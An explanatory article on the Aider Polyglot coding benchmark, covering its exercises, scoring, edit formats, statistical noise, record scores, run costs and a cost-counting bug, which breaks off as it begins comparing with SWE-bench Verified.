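# Frontier model scores on the Aider Polyglot code-editing benchmark

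## How the benchmark turns a model's edits into a score

Aider Polyglot tests how well large language models write and edit code, using 225 programming exercises in six languages. A model's headline score, its pass rate, is the share of exercises in which its code passes every unit test (a small automatic check of what a program does) within two attempts. Paul Gauthier published the benchmark in December 2024 to compare the models people use with Aider, the open-source coding tool he develops. Programmers use Aider in a terminal to ask a language model to change code on their own machine.

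The exercises come from Exercism, a website where people practise programming. Each one has instructions, a starter file with empty functions to fill in, and a file of unit tests.

### From 133 exercises to 225

Gauthier's first benchmark, from mid-2023, had the narrower purpose of finding out which format Aider should ask models to use for their edits. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* describes his tests of several formats on 133 Python exercises from Exercism. Aider soon used the same benchmark to rank models. In March 2024, for instance, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored higher than every OpenAI model (Aider, 2024).

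By late 2024 the best models passed more than 80% of the 133 exercises, which left only about two dozen to tell them apart. This is called saturation, when scores are so close to the maximum that a better model has little room to score higher. Gauthier therefore had seven strong models try Exercism's exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, and kept only those that three or fewer models solved. According to LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot Edit*, the aim was for top models to score between 5% and 50%.

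The rule left 49 exercises in JavaScript, 47 in Java, 39 in Go, 34 in Python, 30 in Rust and 26 in C++. If no more than three of the seven models solved any one exercise, their average score on that first run cannot have exceeded three sevenths, or 43%. OpenAI's o1 nevertheless initially scored about 62%, above the intended range.

### One exercise from prompt to verdict

In "book-store", one of the Python exercises, a shop sells five different books at $8 each and discounts sets of different titles: 5% for two, 10% for three, 20% for four and 25% for five. The task is to compute the lowest price for any basket. The starter file contains one empty function, `total(basket)`.

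The harness, the program that runs the benchmark, sends the model the instructions and the starter file. It adds a standard closing paragraph, reproduced in Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, that requires the model to edit the listed files, keep the names of existing functions and use only standard libraries. The harness then writes the model's changes into the file and runs the tests with the usual tool for the language (pytest for Python, cargo test for Rust). The benchmark runs inside a sealed-off container because nobody has reviewed the model's code beforehand.

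If the model's code always forms the largest possible set first, which is the obvious approach, it works for most baskets but gives the wrong price for some. One example is a basket of eight books with two copies each of three titles and one copy each of two others. A set of five plus a set of three costs $51.60, while two sets of four cost $51.20. One test covers this case, so the attempt fails.

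The harness now sends the model the error output, which shows the price the program returned and the price the test expected. It adds the instruction "The tests are correct, don't try and change them" and asks for a fix. The model never sees the tests' source code, only the output when they fail, which Aider's older Python benchmark limited to the first 50 lines. If the second version passes every test, the exercise counts as solved; otherwise it earns no credit, even if only one test out of twenty fails.

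Gauthier allowed a second attempt partly for fairness. Exercism's instructions can be vague about details that the tests check, and he thought most human programmers would fail some tests on their first try too. The harness records the pass rate after each attempt, but the leaderboard ranks models by the rate after the second.

Each leaderboard row has a handful of columns besides the model's name. The right side of this table shows the entry for o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, in *Aider*, Steel.dev's copy of the leaderboard.

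| Column | Meaning | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | Pass rate after the second attempt | 76.9% |
| Correct edit format | Share of exercises in which the model kept to the required form of writing changes | 93.8% |
| Edit format | The form that the harness required | diff |
| Cost | Price in dollars of the model calls for all 225 exercises | about $13.75 |

A further column, headed "command", holds the line a user types to start Aider with that model.

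### How a correct solution can fail

A model in this benchmark has no direct access to the file, so it writes its edits as text and the harness applies them. The edit format specifies how the model must write those edits. In "whole", the model writes out the complete new file. In "diff", it writes one or more search-and-replace blocks, each with lines copied from the existing file and their replacements. Steel.dev also lists "diff-fenced", a variant of diff, and "architect", in which one model works out the solution and a second one writes the edits.

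The whole format is simple but wasteful, since changing one line of a long file means outputting all the others again. The diff format requires less output but is easier to get wrong. If the model miscopies a line it is meant to replace, the harness can't find a match and doesn't apply the change, however good the new code is. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) also points out that when the copied lines occur twice in a file, Aider's method changes the first occurrence, which may be the wrong one.

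Weaker models have the most trouble with the diff format. In Gauthier's 2023 tests, the June version of GPT-3.5 passed 39% of the Python exercises on its first attempt with whole and about 19% with diff. Even when it formatted a diff correctly, it often pasted the entire old file into the search half and the entire new file into the other, which uses more tokens (the chunks of text by which model use is priced) than whole would have. GPT-4 did about equally well with both formats. *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026), a study of models for Flutter and Dart code, likewise summarises Aider's later results as showing that diff formats save tokens but produce more edits that cannot be applied, especially with weak models.

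*CWM* (2025), the report on a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta, shows that the choice of edit format can greatly affect a model's score. The model scored 35.1% with whole. Meta had not optimised it for diff, and the report calls its diff results uncompetitive without giving a figure. In a table in the same report, the highest scores, up to 84.9% for OpenAI's o3-pro, all belong to models that used diff. Those models are different and mostly stronger, and strong models can handle diff, which is cheaper to run, so the table doesn't show that diff raises scores. Meta also altered the harness to suit its model, removing the worked examples from the prompt and switching off automatic checks of code style, so its 35.1% comes from a slightly different test than the leaderboard's scores.

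A fair comparison tests the same model in both formats. OpenAI published one in April 2025, in the appendix to *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*.

| Model | Whole | Diff | Whole minus diff (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 30.7% | 18.2% | 12.5 |
| o3-mini (high) | 66.7% | 60.4% | 6.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 9.8% | 6.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.7% | 31.6% | 3.1 |
| o1 (high) | 64.6% | 61.7% | 2.9 |
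| GPT-4o mini | 3.6% | 2.7% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.6% | 52.9% | −1.3 |

GPT-4o solved 28 fewer exercises when it had to write search-and-replace blocks than when it wrote whole files, a drop of two fifths. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had trained specifically to follow diff formats, had no such drop. So part of the rise from GPT-4o's 18.2% to GPT-4.1's 52.9% reflects more reliable formatting of edits. When both models wrote whole files, the gain was 21 points instead of 35.

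The "correct edit format" column roughly shows how much a model might be losing to badly formatted edits. OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both scored 72.0% in Steel.dev's copy, but o4-mini broke the format in 21 exercises and Opus 4 in six. Bad formatting therefore lost o4-mini at most 21 exercises. It may have solved some of them anyway with a well-formed second reply, and it would have failed others in any format.

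### Which gaps between models mean something

With only 225 exercises, luck matters. If one treats them as a random draw from a large stock of similar exercises, the standard error of a pass rate *p* is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / 225).

The standard error is 3.2 percentage points at a score of 62% and 2.2 at 88%. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a score of 62% is compatible with a true rate from 56% to 68%, and a score of 88% with a true rate from 84% to 92%.

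The difference between two models' scores includes the error in both. For two independent scores near 62%, the gap has to reach about nine points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Near 88%, it has to reach about six. Many neighboring entries on the leaderboard are closer than that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took first place in February 2025 with 64.9% (Willison, *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet*), two exercises ahead of the next entry, which had 64.0%. By the same estimate, chance could also explain o3's 4.9-point lead over o4-mini, but GPT-4o's 12.5-point loss with the diff format is clearly too large for that.

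Treating two models' scores as unrelated overstates the uncertainty in the gap between them, because all models face the same 225 exercises. Exercises that both models pass or both fail contribute nothing to the gap. Suppose one model passes 180 exercises and another passes 170, a gap of 4.4 percentage points. If the scores are treated as unrelated, the standard error of the gap is 3.9 points, and the gap looks like noise. But if the models disagree on only 14 exercises and the first model passes 12 of those, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, and the gap is hard to attribute to luck. If they disagree on 50 and split them 30 to 20, the standard error is 3.1 points, and the gap could still be luck. The leaderboard publishes only totals, so readers would have to run both models themselves to make this calculation.

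A model's score can also vary between runs. Gauthier found in 2023 that OpenAI's models gave different replies to identical requests, even on the setting meant to prevent this, and that some exercises passed or failed depending on the reply. He ran all 133 Python exercises ten times with one version of GPT-3.5 and saw no large swings in the total. That is reassuring, but he ran this check with only one model on the older test, before the release of models that reason at length before answering.

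### The models that chose the exercises

The selection method creates a bias that adding more exercises would not remove. Gauthier kept exercises because particular models had failed them, and some of those failures were bad luck. For example, if each of the seven models had a 50% chance of solving any exercise, about half of the exercises would be solved by three or fewer models, and only those would be kept. The models would have averaged 34% on the kept exercises in the selection run, but they would average 50% on a second run without having changed.

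Real exercises are less evenly balanced than that. A given model nearly always solves or nearly always fails many of them, and a second run changes little on these, so the true effect is surely smaller than 16 points. Even so, scores from the selection run understate the seven models' ability. A fresh run removes the bad luck, but the test still consists of exercises that were especially hard for those seven. A later model with different weak spots doesn't have this disadvantage. Part of the score gap between the 2024 models and their successors therefore comes from how the exercises were chosen.

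### The C++ tests before and after February 2025

Exercism's C++ test files come with only the first test active, which affected early scores. Learners working on their own computers are meant to pass one test and then activate the next, according to a reply in the forum thread *Testing C++ code on Exercism*. Running all the tests at once requires defining a setting called EXERCISM_RUN_ALL_TESTS.

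Aider's script for C++ did not run every test in an exercise until a change on February 6, 2025. Before then, a program that passed only the first test could apparently count as a full solution. At the same time, Aider's maintainers added the Boost libraries, a widely used collection of C++ code, to the container. Without them, any exercise that needs Boost would have failed to compile, whatever the model wrote. The two changes affected C++ results in opposite directions, so it is not obvious whether a typical score rose or fell. The 26 C++ exercises make up 11.6% of the benchmark, which limits the effect. A model that lost five of them under the stricter tests would drop 2.2 points, less than one standard error for most scores.

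Aider does not seem to have rerun the earlier models. Wizwand's *Code Editing on Aider-Polyglot*, a collection of published results, lists o1-mini at 32.9% in January 2025, before the change. The table in *CWM*, which took its comparison scores from the official leaderboard later that year, still lists it at 32.9%. A new run could have produced the same score, but that is unlikely. Aider's instructions for the harness don't mention a rerun either. They do require every result to include its date and the version of the code that produced it, so readers can tell which C++ tests were used for a given score.

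## How the record score rose, and who recorded it

The best score on Aider Polyglot rose from 61.7% to 88.0% in under eight months. OpenAI's o1 set the first record when the benchmark launched in December 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-5 set the latest record on the leaderboard in August 2025. The dates below are the months when developers released the models.

| Date | Record holder | Pass rate | Exercises failed |
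|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 61.7% | about 86 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (two models) | 64.0% | 81 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 64.9% | 79 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, first preview (Google) | 72.9% | 61 |
| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 79.6% or 81.3% | 46 or 42 |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June preview (Google) | 83.1% | 38 |
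| June 2025 | o3-pro (OpenAI) | 84.9% | 34 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 88.0% | 27 |

Nearly all of these figures come from Aider's leaderboard. Steel.dev's copy, dated June 2026, has the scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro's 72.9% onwards, and Willison's table from February 2025 has the two earlier ones. Epoch AI's page *o1* rounds that model's score to 62%. A short-lived record may be missing, because a copy made in 2026 can't show entries that Aider had already replaced.

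DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the January record together, with R1 working out each solution and Sonnet writing the edits. R1 alone scored 56.9%, according to a table in Helicone's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, and would not have taken the record. Pairing models doesn't always raise the score, though. Steel.dev lists o3 with GPT-4.1 as its editor at 78.2%, three points below o3 alone.

o3 has two scores because OpenAI and Aider each ran it, and either one would have been a record. The June preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro held first place for five days at most. Google released it on June 5 and OpenAI released o3-pro on June 10, by the dates in AI Stats, a website that collects benchmark results. The preview also needed a budget of 32,000 thinking tokens to reach 83.1%. On its default setting it scored 79.1%, below Aider's figure for o3. R&D World reported a third number, 82.2%, when the model came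 out.

### How fast the failures fell

The record rose 26.3 percentage points between the benchmark's launch on December 21, 2024 and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, or about 3.5 points a month. Percentage points are a poor measure of progress near the maximum score, since at that pace the record would have passed 100% before the end of November 2025.

The failure rate works better. It fell from 38.3% to 12.0% over the same period, so the time it took to halve was

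7.5 / log₂(38.3 / 12.0) ≈ 4.5 months.

The same gain in points removes a larger share of a model's failures when fewer are left. Solving nine more exercises, a gain of four points, would have removed about a tenth of o1's failures but would remove a third of GPT-5's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) also measures the gain by failures removed, and describes the new record as a one-third reduction in error rate compared to o3. The reduction is 36% using Aider's figure for o3 and 41% using OpenAI's.

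Another option is log-odds, the logarithm of the number of passes divided by the number of failures. o1 passed 1.6 exercises for each one it failed, and GPT-5 passed 7.3. Log-odds have no ceiling and are symmetric around 50%, so a rise from 2% to 4% counts as much as a rise from 96% to 98%. The failure rate would barely change in the first case, falling from 98% to 96%. If a model's skill grows steadily on a mix of easy and hard exercises, its pass rate tends to follow an S-shaped curve, while its log-odds are closer to a straight line.

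The halving time of 4.5 months is calculated from only two scores, o1's and GPT-5's, and choosing different scores changes it a lot. The failure rate fell at a pace that would halve it in about 17 months between o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in about three and a half months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5. If the o1 and GPT-5 runs are treated as independent, sampling error gives the 4.5-month figure a 95% range of roughly 3.4 to 6.8 months. Aider also changed its C++ tests in February 2025, after o1's run and before GPT-5's. The figure is a fair summary of the seven and a half months between o1 and GPT-5, but a weak basis for a forecast.

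### Who runs the models

Gauthier has run models himself, and other users can submit results. Aider's instructions show that the harness writes a record of each run. Aider keeps these records in one data file, which supplies the leaderboard.

In February 2025 Willison praised Gauthier as "very responsive at evaluating new models". Two months later tuannh99 (2025), who had submitted a result for a pair of models, wrote to ask whether Gauthier had looked at it, acknowledging that new models must be keeping him busy. Another user calculated that the pair's score of 75% would put it in second place. No pair with that score appears in Steel.dev's copy from June 2026, so Aider probably never added the result.

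Several websites republish Aider's numbers. Epoch AI states on its benchmark page that it adds data directly from Aider's leaderboard, and Steel.dev credits the same leaderboard for every row. A GPT-5 score of 88.0% on all three sites would therefore be a single measurement. OpenAI's announcement of 88% on August 7 provides separate confirmation. Aider's own run, on August 23, came to 198 of 225 exercises, or exactly 88.0%.

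Scores on websites that combine leaderboard entries with developers' claims need more caution. AI Stats labels GPT-5's 88% "Pass @ 1", which normally means a single attempt, but Aider recorded 52.0% after the first attempt and 88.0% after the second. AI Stats also lists 82.2% for a text-to-speech version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a score it inferred from another model in the same family.

### Missing runs after August 2025

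GPT-5 holds the record partly because Aider stopped testing its rivals. A December 23, 2025 copy of Aider's data contains only two runs after those of GPT-5. Both are from October 3 and test DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 74.2% with reasoning and 70.2% without. The later date on the leaderboard page, November 20, 2025, is when the page's files last changed and doesn't indicate a new run.

Aider's developers continued to work on the coding tool itself. By late December, they had added settings that let users work with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The data file has no benchmark runs for any of these models, for Claude Opus 4.5, or for GPT-5 mini, which scored 71.6% in OpenAI's own tests.

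The gap was still there in mid-2026. Steel.dev's June 8 copy of the leaderboard has GPT-5 in first place and no model newer than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and Epoch AI's best score for the benchmark was also still 88% that month. A chart of the leaderboard goes flat after August 2025 because newer frontier models are missing from it, so it can't show whether they score higher.

Other published scores only partly fill the gap. *AI benchmarks*, another collection of results, from There's AI For That, lists Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 89.4%. That would beat the previous record by about three exercises. If failures had kept halving every 4.5 months, the record would have been near 93% by then.

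The 89.4% also doesn't correspond to a whole number of exercises, since 201 out of 225 is 89.3% and 202 is 89.8%. It may be an average of several runs, or leave some exercises out. o1's 61.7% doesn't quite match a whole number either. The same website lists GPT-5.1 at 88.0%, the same as GPT-5, which could be a real tie or a copied figure.

AI Stats lists Seed 2.0 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, at 80% for February 2026. The figure comes from ByteDance's own benchmark table. It is eight points below GPT-5's score from six months earlier, so it is not a record.

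### When developers and the leaderboard disagree

A developer's score for a model can differ widely from Aider's. The comparison below includes the launch figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Helicone reproduces, and DeepSeek's own figure, which comes from AI Stats.

| Model | Developer's score | Aider's score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high) | 58.2% | 72.0% | −13.8 |
| o3 (high) | 79.6% | 81.3% | −1.7 |
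| GPT-5 (high) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 74.5% | 74.2% | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | 74.0% | 72.9% | +1.1 |

Four of the five pairs differ by two points or less, which is within the chance variation between two runs of the same model. The Gemini figures also come from different edit formats, whole files for the launch figure and a variant of diff for Aider's.

o4-mini is the exception. Aider's run solved 31 more exercises than OpenAI's, far too many to put down to chance. Both used high reasoning effort (the setting for how much a model thinks before it answers) and the diff format, so neither of these explains the gap. Different versions of the harness or of the model might, but that is a guess. On OpenAI's figure, o4-mini is clearly weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro's March preview; on Aider's, the two are level.

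OpenAI's scores for o3 and o4-mini are lower than Aider's, which is also surprising, because one might expect developers to publish flattering numbers. The scores are noisy in both directions. If two runs of o4-mini can differ by 14 points for no known reason, Claude Opus 4.5's 1.4-point lead over GPT-5, which comes from different testers' scores, doesn't establish which model is better.

### Is the test saturated?

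The benchmark is very nearly saturated for the strongest models under the standard two-attempt rule. GPT-5 leaves 27 exercises unsolved, about as many as the best models left on Gauthier's first benchmark when he replaced it.

The top scores on the leaderboard are already close. GPT-5 solved 198 exercises at high reasoning effort and 195 at medium, and o3-pro solved 191. Chance could explain either gap. By the same standard, a new model would have to solve about 211 exercises for its lead over GPT-5 to be unlikely to be due to chance. That leaves only 14 exercises to distinguish between models that are clearly better than GPT-5.

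The highest achievable score may also be below 225. Gauthier chose exercises that models tended to fail, so he may have included some with faulty tests or misleading instructions, and these could be among the last 27.

In spring 2025, Klimov reported in *Refact.ai Agent scores highest on Aider's Polyglot Benchmark* that his company's coding agent had passed 210 of the 225 exercises (93.3%), when the highest score on the leaderboard was 72.9%. If that is right, at most 15 exercises are impossible to pass. The result doesn't belong in the table of records because it is a company's claim about its own product, and the agent ran in the company's own harness, where it could plan, test and refine its code.

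The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 64.9% in Aider's harness. The same model scored 28 points higher with a different program around it and more chances to correct itself. Lita, a 2025 study of coding agents, also found that strong models came close to solving the whole benchmark when they had more attempts. Many of the failures on the leaderboard seem to come from the two-attempt limit, and exercises that no model can solve are probably a small part of the total.

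First-attempt scores leave much more room for improvement. Aider records the pass rates for both the first and second attempts, so one can calculate how many of its initial failures each model fixed after seeing the error output.

| Model | Solved on first attempt | Solved after second | Share of first failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 117 (52.0%) | 198 (88.0%) | 75% |
| GPT-5 (low) | 97 (43.1%) | 183 (81.3%) | 67% |
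| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (with reasoning) | 89 (39.6%) | 167 (74.2%) | 57% |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 31 (13.8%) | 94 (41.8%) | 32% |

GPT-5 failed almost half of the exercises on its first try, and 81 of its 198 passes came on the second. The last row, for an open-weight OpenAI model, shows that the benchmark still separates weaker models well, even by the usual measure.

Researchers can make the test harder again by dropping the second attempt. *Hyperagents*, a 2026 paper on self-improving AI agents, counts only first attempts, so its scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's. However, the highest achievable first-attempt score is probably some way below 100%, because some of Exercism's instructions are vague.

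## What a run costs and what the money buys

The most expensive run in the published Aider Polyglot results was o1's, which cost $186.50 for all 225 exercises. A little over nine months later, a run of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp cost $1.30 and solved 28 more exercises than o1 had.

AI companies charge by the token, with one price for input (the text a user sends) and a higher one for output (the text the model writes). Output includes reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while it thinks, which users often never see. Each request to a model therefore costs

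input tokens × input price + (visible output tokens + reasoning tokens) × output price,

and the run cost is the sum over all requests. An exercise normally takes one request if the model passes on its first attempt and two if it doesn't.

Since June 2025, o3 has cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 3,000 tokens of input, 1,500 of code and 8,500 of reasoning costs 8.6 cents, including 6.8 cents for the reasoning. If the tests fail, the harness sends the earlier exchange again with the error output, and the model generates new reasoning and code. With 6,000 tokens of input and the same number of output tokens, this second request costs 9.2 cents. These token counts are invented, but they are about the right size, since o3's run at high effort averaged 9.4 cents per exercise.

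### Why the price per token is a poor guide

In April 2025 Gauthier posted the scores and run costs of nine models on Hacker News, in reply to a user, modeless, who had compared models by price per million output tokens. Another user, jsnell, welcomed the new cost column and pointed out that the price per token no longer shows what a model costs to use, because the number of tokens a model uses on the same problem can vary tenfold with how much thinking it is told to do.

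o3 and GPT-4.1 are a clean example because, after OpenAI cut o3's price in June 2025, both cost exactly the same per token. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, cost $9.86 for the whole benchmark. o3 at high effort cost $21.23. The entire difference comes from the number of tokens.

Thinking can also offset most of a large difference in token price. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4, and Google charged $10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on prompts of ordinary length. But Opus 4's run cost only about a third more than the run of Gemini's June preview, so Gemini must have written several times as many tokens.

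The table lists the main runs from most to least expensive. The costs for o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the R1 pair come from Willison, and the others from Steel.dev.

| Model | Pass rate | Run cost | Cost per exercise solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (high) | 61.7% | $186.50 | $1.34 |
| o3-pro (high) | 84.9% | $146.32 | $0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4 (32,000 thinking tokens) | 72.0% | $65.75 | $0.41 |
| Grok 4 (high) | 79.6% | $59.62 | $0.33 |
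| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June preview (32,000 thinking tokens) | 83.1% | $49.88 | $0.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (32,000 thinking tokens) | 64.9% | $36.83 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 88.0% | $29.08 | $0.15 |
| o3 (high) | 81.3% | $21.23 | $0.12 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 86.7% | $17.69 | $0.09 |
| DeepSeek R1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | $13.29 | $0.09 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 81.3% | $10.37 | $0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (with reasoning) | 74.2% | $1.30 | $0.01 |

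On score and cost alone, only the three GPT-5 runs and the DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp run are worth choosing. For each of the other eight, another run in the table cost less and scored at least as well. For example, o3-pro cost eight times as much as GPT-5 at medium effort and solved four fewer exercises.

### What more thinking buys

GPT-5's three runs show diminishing returns from extra thinking. At low effort the model solved 183 exercises for $10.37. At medium effort it solved 12 more for another $7.32, or 61 cents per additional exercise. At high effort it solved three more than at medium for another $11.39, or $3.80 each. A difference of three exercises is well within the noise, so the extra $11.39 may have bought no improvement.

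Three other models have runs at two settings.

| Model | Change in setting | Extra exercises solved | Extra cost | Cost per extra exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June preview | default to 32,000 thinking tokens | 9 | $4.28 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5 | low to medium | 12 | $7.32 | $0.61 |
| o3 | default to high | 10 | $7.48 | $0.75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no thinking to 32,000 thinking tokens | 10 | $19.11 | $1.91 |
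| GPT-5 | medium to high | 3 | $11.39 | $3.80 |

Chance could explain any one of these gains if the two runs are treated as independent, but it is a poor explanation for all four. Together, the models solved 44 more exercises at their highest settings than at their lowest, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. More thinking seems to help, but the prices in the last column are rough.

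Seeing the error output before a second attempt lets a model fix some of the mistakes that longer thinking would have avoided. GPT-5 solved 20 more exercises at high effort than at low on the first attempt, but the gap narrowed to 15 after the second.

OpenAI's o3-pro was another way to spend more on each answer, at ten times the price of o3 per token. In *TAI #157*, a June 2025 newsletter from the company Towards AI, Louie wrote that o3-pro very likely makes several attempts at a problem in parallel and picks the best. o3-pro solved eight more exercises than o3 at high effort and cost $125 more, or nearly $16 per additional exercise. The eight-exercise gap is also within the noise.

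### The record's cost and the cost of a fixed score

The cost of setting a new record has shown no clear trend. o1's record cost $186.50, and the R1 pair beat that score a month later for a fourteenth of the cost. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's record then cost $36.83, and o3's would have cost a little over $100 at its April 2025 prices. The next records cost $49.88 with the June preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, $146.32 with o3-pro and $29.08 with GPT-5. Each of these costs depends on how much one company charged and how long it let its model think.

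The cost of reaching a given score has fallen much more consistently. The next table lists each run that scored above 60%, roughly o1's level, for less money than any earlier known run above that score.

| Date | Cheapest known run above 60% | Pass rate | Run cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 (high) | 61.7% | $186.50 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | $13.29 |
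| June 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 71.4% | about $4.80 |
| October 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (with reasoning) | 74.2% | $1.30 |

The June figure comes from Aider's own leaderboard. Steel.dev's copy lists only the top 15 entries, the lowest of which scored 72.0%, so the table could be missing a cheaper run that scored between 60% and 72%. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp without reasoning scored 70.2% and probably used fewer tokens.

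From o1 to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the cost fell by a factor of 143 in a little over nine months, halving about every six weeks. That rate is misleading because the cost fell more than tenfold in the first month, when a much cheaper competitor to o1 appeared. From the R1 pair in January, the cost fell by a factor of ten in a little over eight months, halving about every two and a half months. Even without the last entry, it fell by a factor of 2.8 between January and June, halving about every three months.

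GPT-5 at low effort and o3 at high effort both solved 183 exercises (81.3%), for $10.37 and $21.23 respectively. Comparing runs with the same score avoids relying on a threshold that later models clear easily. GPT-5 halved the cost of this score within two months of o3's price cut. Measured from o3's original price in April, the cost fell by a factor of ten in under four months, with a factor of five from OpenAI's price cut for o3 and a factor of two from the new model.

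OpenAI announced in April 2025 that GPT-4.1 mini matched or exceeded GPT-4o "in intelligence evals" at 83% less cost. In Gauthier's results, a run with GPT-4.1 mini cost 70% less, $1.99 compared with $6.74. The smaller saving suggests that GPT-4.1 mini used more tokens than GPT-4o on the same exercises. GPT-4.1 mini solved 73 exercises and GPT-4o solved 41, partly because GPT-4o had trouble with the diff format.

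### A price cut of 80% in one day

The leaderboard's costs depend on prices on the day of the run, and those prices change. On June 10, 2025, OpenAI cut o3's price from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens, "for the very same model" (Willison, 2025). An OpenAI employee attributed the cut to engineers who had made the model cheaper to run.

After the cut, every earlier cost figure for o3 was five times what a user would pay. Louie's newsletter that week listed o3 at 79.6% and $22 "at the new pricing", while Steel.dev's later copy has 81.3% and $21.23. Both numbers changed, so Aider probably ran the model again after the cut. Or Louie may have combined OpenAI's own score, also 79.6%, with a cost calculated from the new prices. Either way, the same tokens would have cost $106 to $110 before June 10.

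Costs from different months reflect the prices at the time as well as the models. To compare what the models would cost today, a reader would need to multiply each run's token counts by current prices.

### The $6.32 that was wrong

The worst known error in the cost column concerned the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Aider first recorded its run at $6.32. In Gauthier's April list, that made Gemini cheaper than GPT-4.1, at $9.86, even though Gemini scored 20 points higher. At that price, Gemini's run would also have been the cheapest known to score above 60% until June 2025.

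A newer preview of the model, released in May, cost far more to benchmark, which made Gauthier suspicious of the earlier figure. He traced the error to litellm, the package Aider uses to connect to AI companies' models, and published his findings on May 7 in Aider's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 benchmark cost*. The version of litellm used for the earlier run left reasoning tokens out of its counts, so Aider multiplied the correct price by far too few tokens.

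Gauthier traced the error using the code version recorded with each result. An obvious possible cause was litellm's database, which had also contained a wrong price for Gemini. He restored the old version of Aider and entered an absurdly high price in Aider's own database. The reported cost rose sharply, so Aider had been using its own price, which was correct. He then tried different versions of litellm until he found the April 21 change that began counting reasoning tokens properly.

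The true cost is unknown because Google no longer offered the March preview, so Gauthier couldn't run it again. He removed the original figure from the leaderboard. Running the May preview cost $37.41, and if the March preview used about as many tokens, the original figure was too low by a factor of six.

Willison (2025), in *llm-gemini 0.19.1*, described the same mistake in his own software. Google reports answer tokens and thinking tokens separately, and a program has to add them to get the billed output. His corrections were mostly much smaller, such as from 12.3 to 16.3 cents. The error grows with the share of the bill that comes from thinking, and a benchmark of hard exercises makes a model think a lot.

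Gauthier's investigation covered only the Gemini run. Grok 3 Mini Beta, another reasoning model, scored 49.3% for just $0.73 in the same April list, before litellm's correction. That cost may be right, but it is worth checking before anyone relies on it.

Since Aider stopped testing new frontier models, published run costs have become even scarcer than scores. AI Stats, for instance, lists developers' own scores for later models but has no column for run costs.

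### When the cheapest run is not the cheapest choice

The run cost covers only the bill for the model, not the time a programmer spends waiting for an answer, checking it and fixing its mistakes. The wait alone can be long. Louie relayed one user's account of o3-pro taking 14 minutes to answer "Hi".

Counting a programmer's time, even at a modest rate, changes which model is cheapest. Suppose a programmer costs $60 an hour and needs ten minutes to deal with each exercise the model fails.

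| Model | Run cost | Exercises failed | Cost of fixing failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | $29.08 | 27 | $270 | $299 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | $17.69 | 30 | $300 | $318 |
| GPT-5 (low) | $10.37 | 42 | $420 | $430 |
| o3-pro (high) | $146.32 | 34 | $340 | $486 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (with reasoning) | $1.30 | 58 | $580 | $581 |

The model that costs the least to run now has the highest total cost. If a programmer's time costs $60 an hour, GPT-5 at low effort costs less overall than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp once a failure takes more than 34 seconds to fix. High effort costs less overall than medium once a failure takes about four minutes to fix, provided the three extra solutions are not due to chance. The differences in run cost between these models are mostly too small to matter to a programmer who reads and repairs the model's code. They matter much more to someone who runs a model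 thousands of times without supervision and has automatic tests to catch the failures.

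## What the scores say beside other measures of coding ability

Aider Polyglot covers a narrow part of programming. Its exercises are short and self-contained, and the instructions and starter file contain most of the information a model needs. In other tests, models repair large existing programs, work at a command line or attempt jobs that would take a person many hours. Results from those tests help show how much of the rise from 62% to 88% reflects wider coding ability.

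SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as an "issue", a bug report or feature request on the code-hosting site GitHub, that a programmer later resolved. The model gets the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix. Its change must pass hidden tests that the old code failed, without breaking anything that already worked. Django, a web framework, supplies 231 of the 500 problems (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

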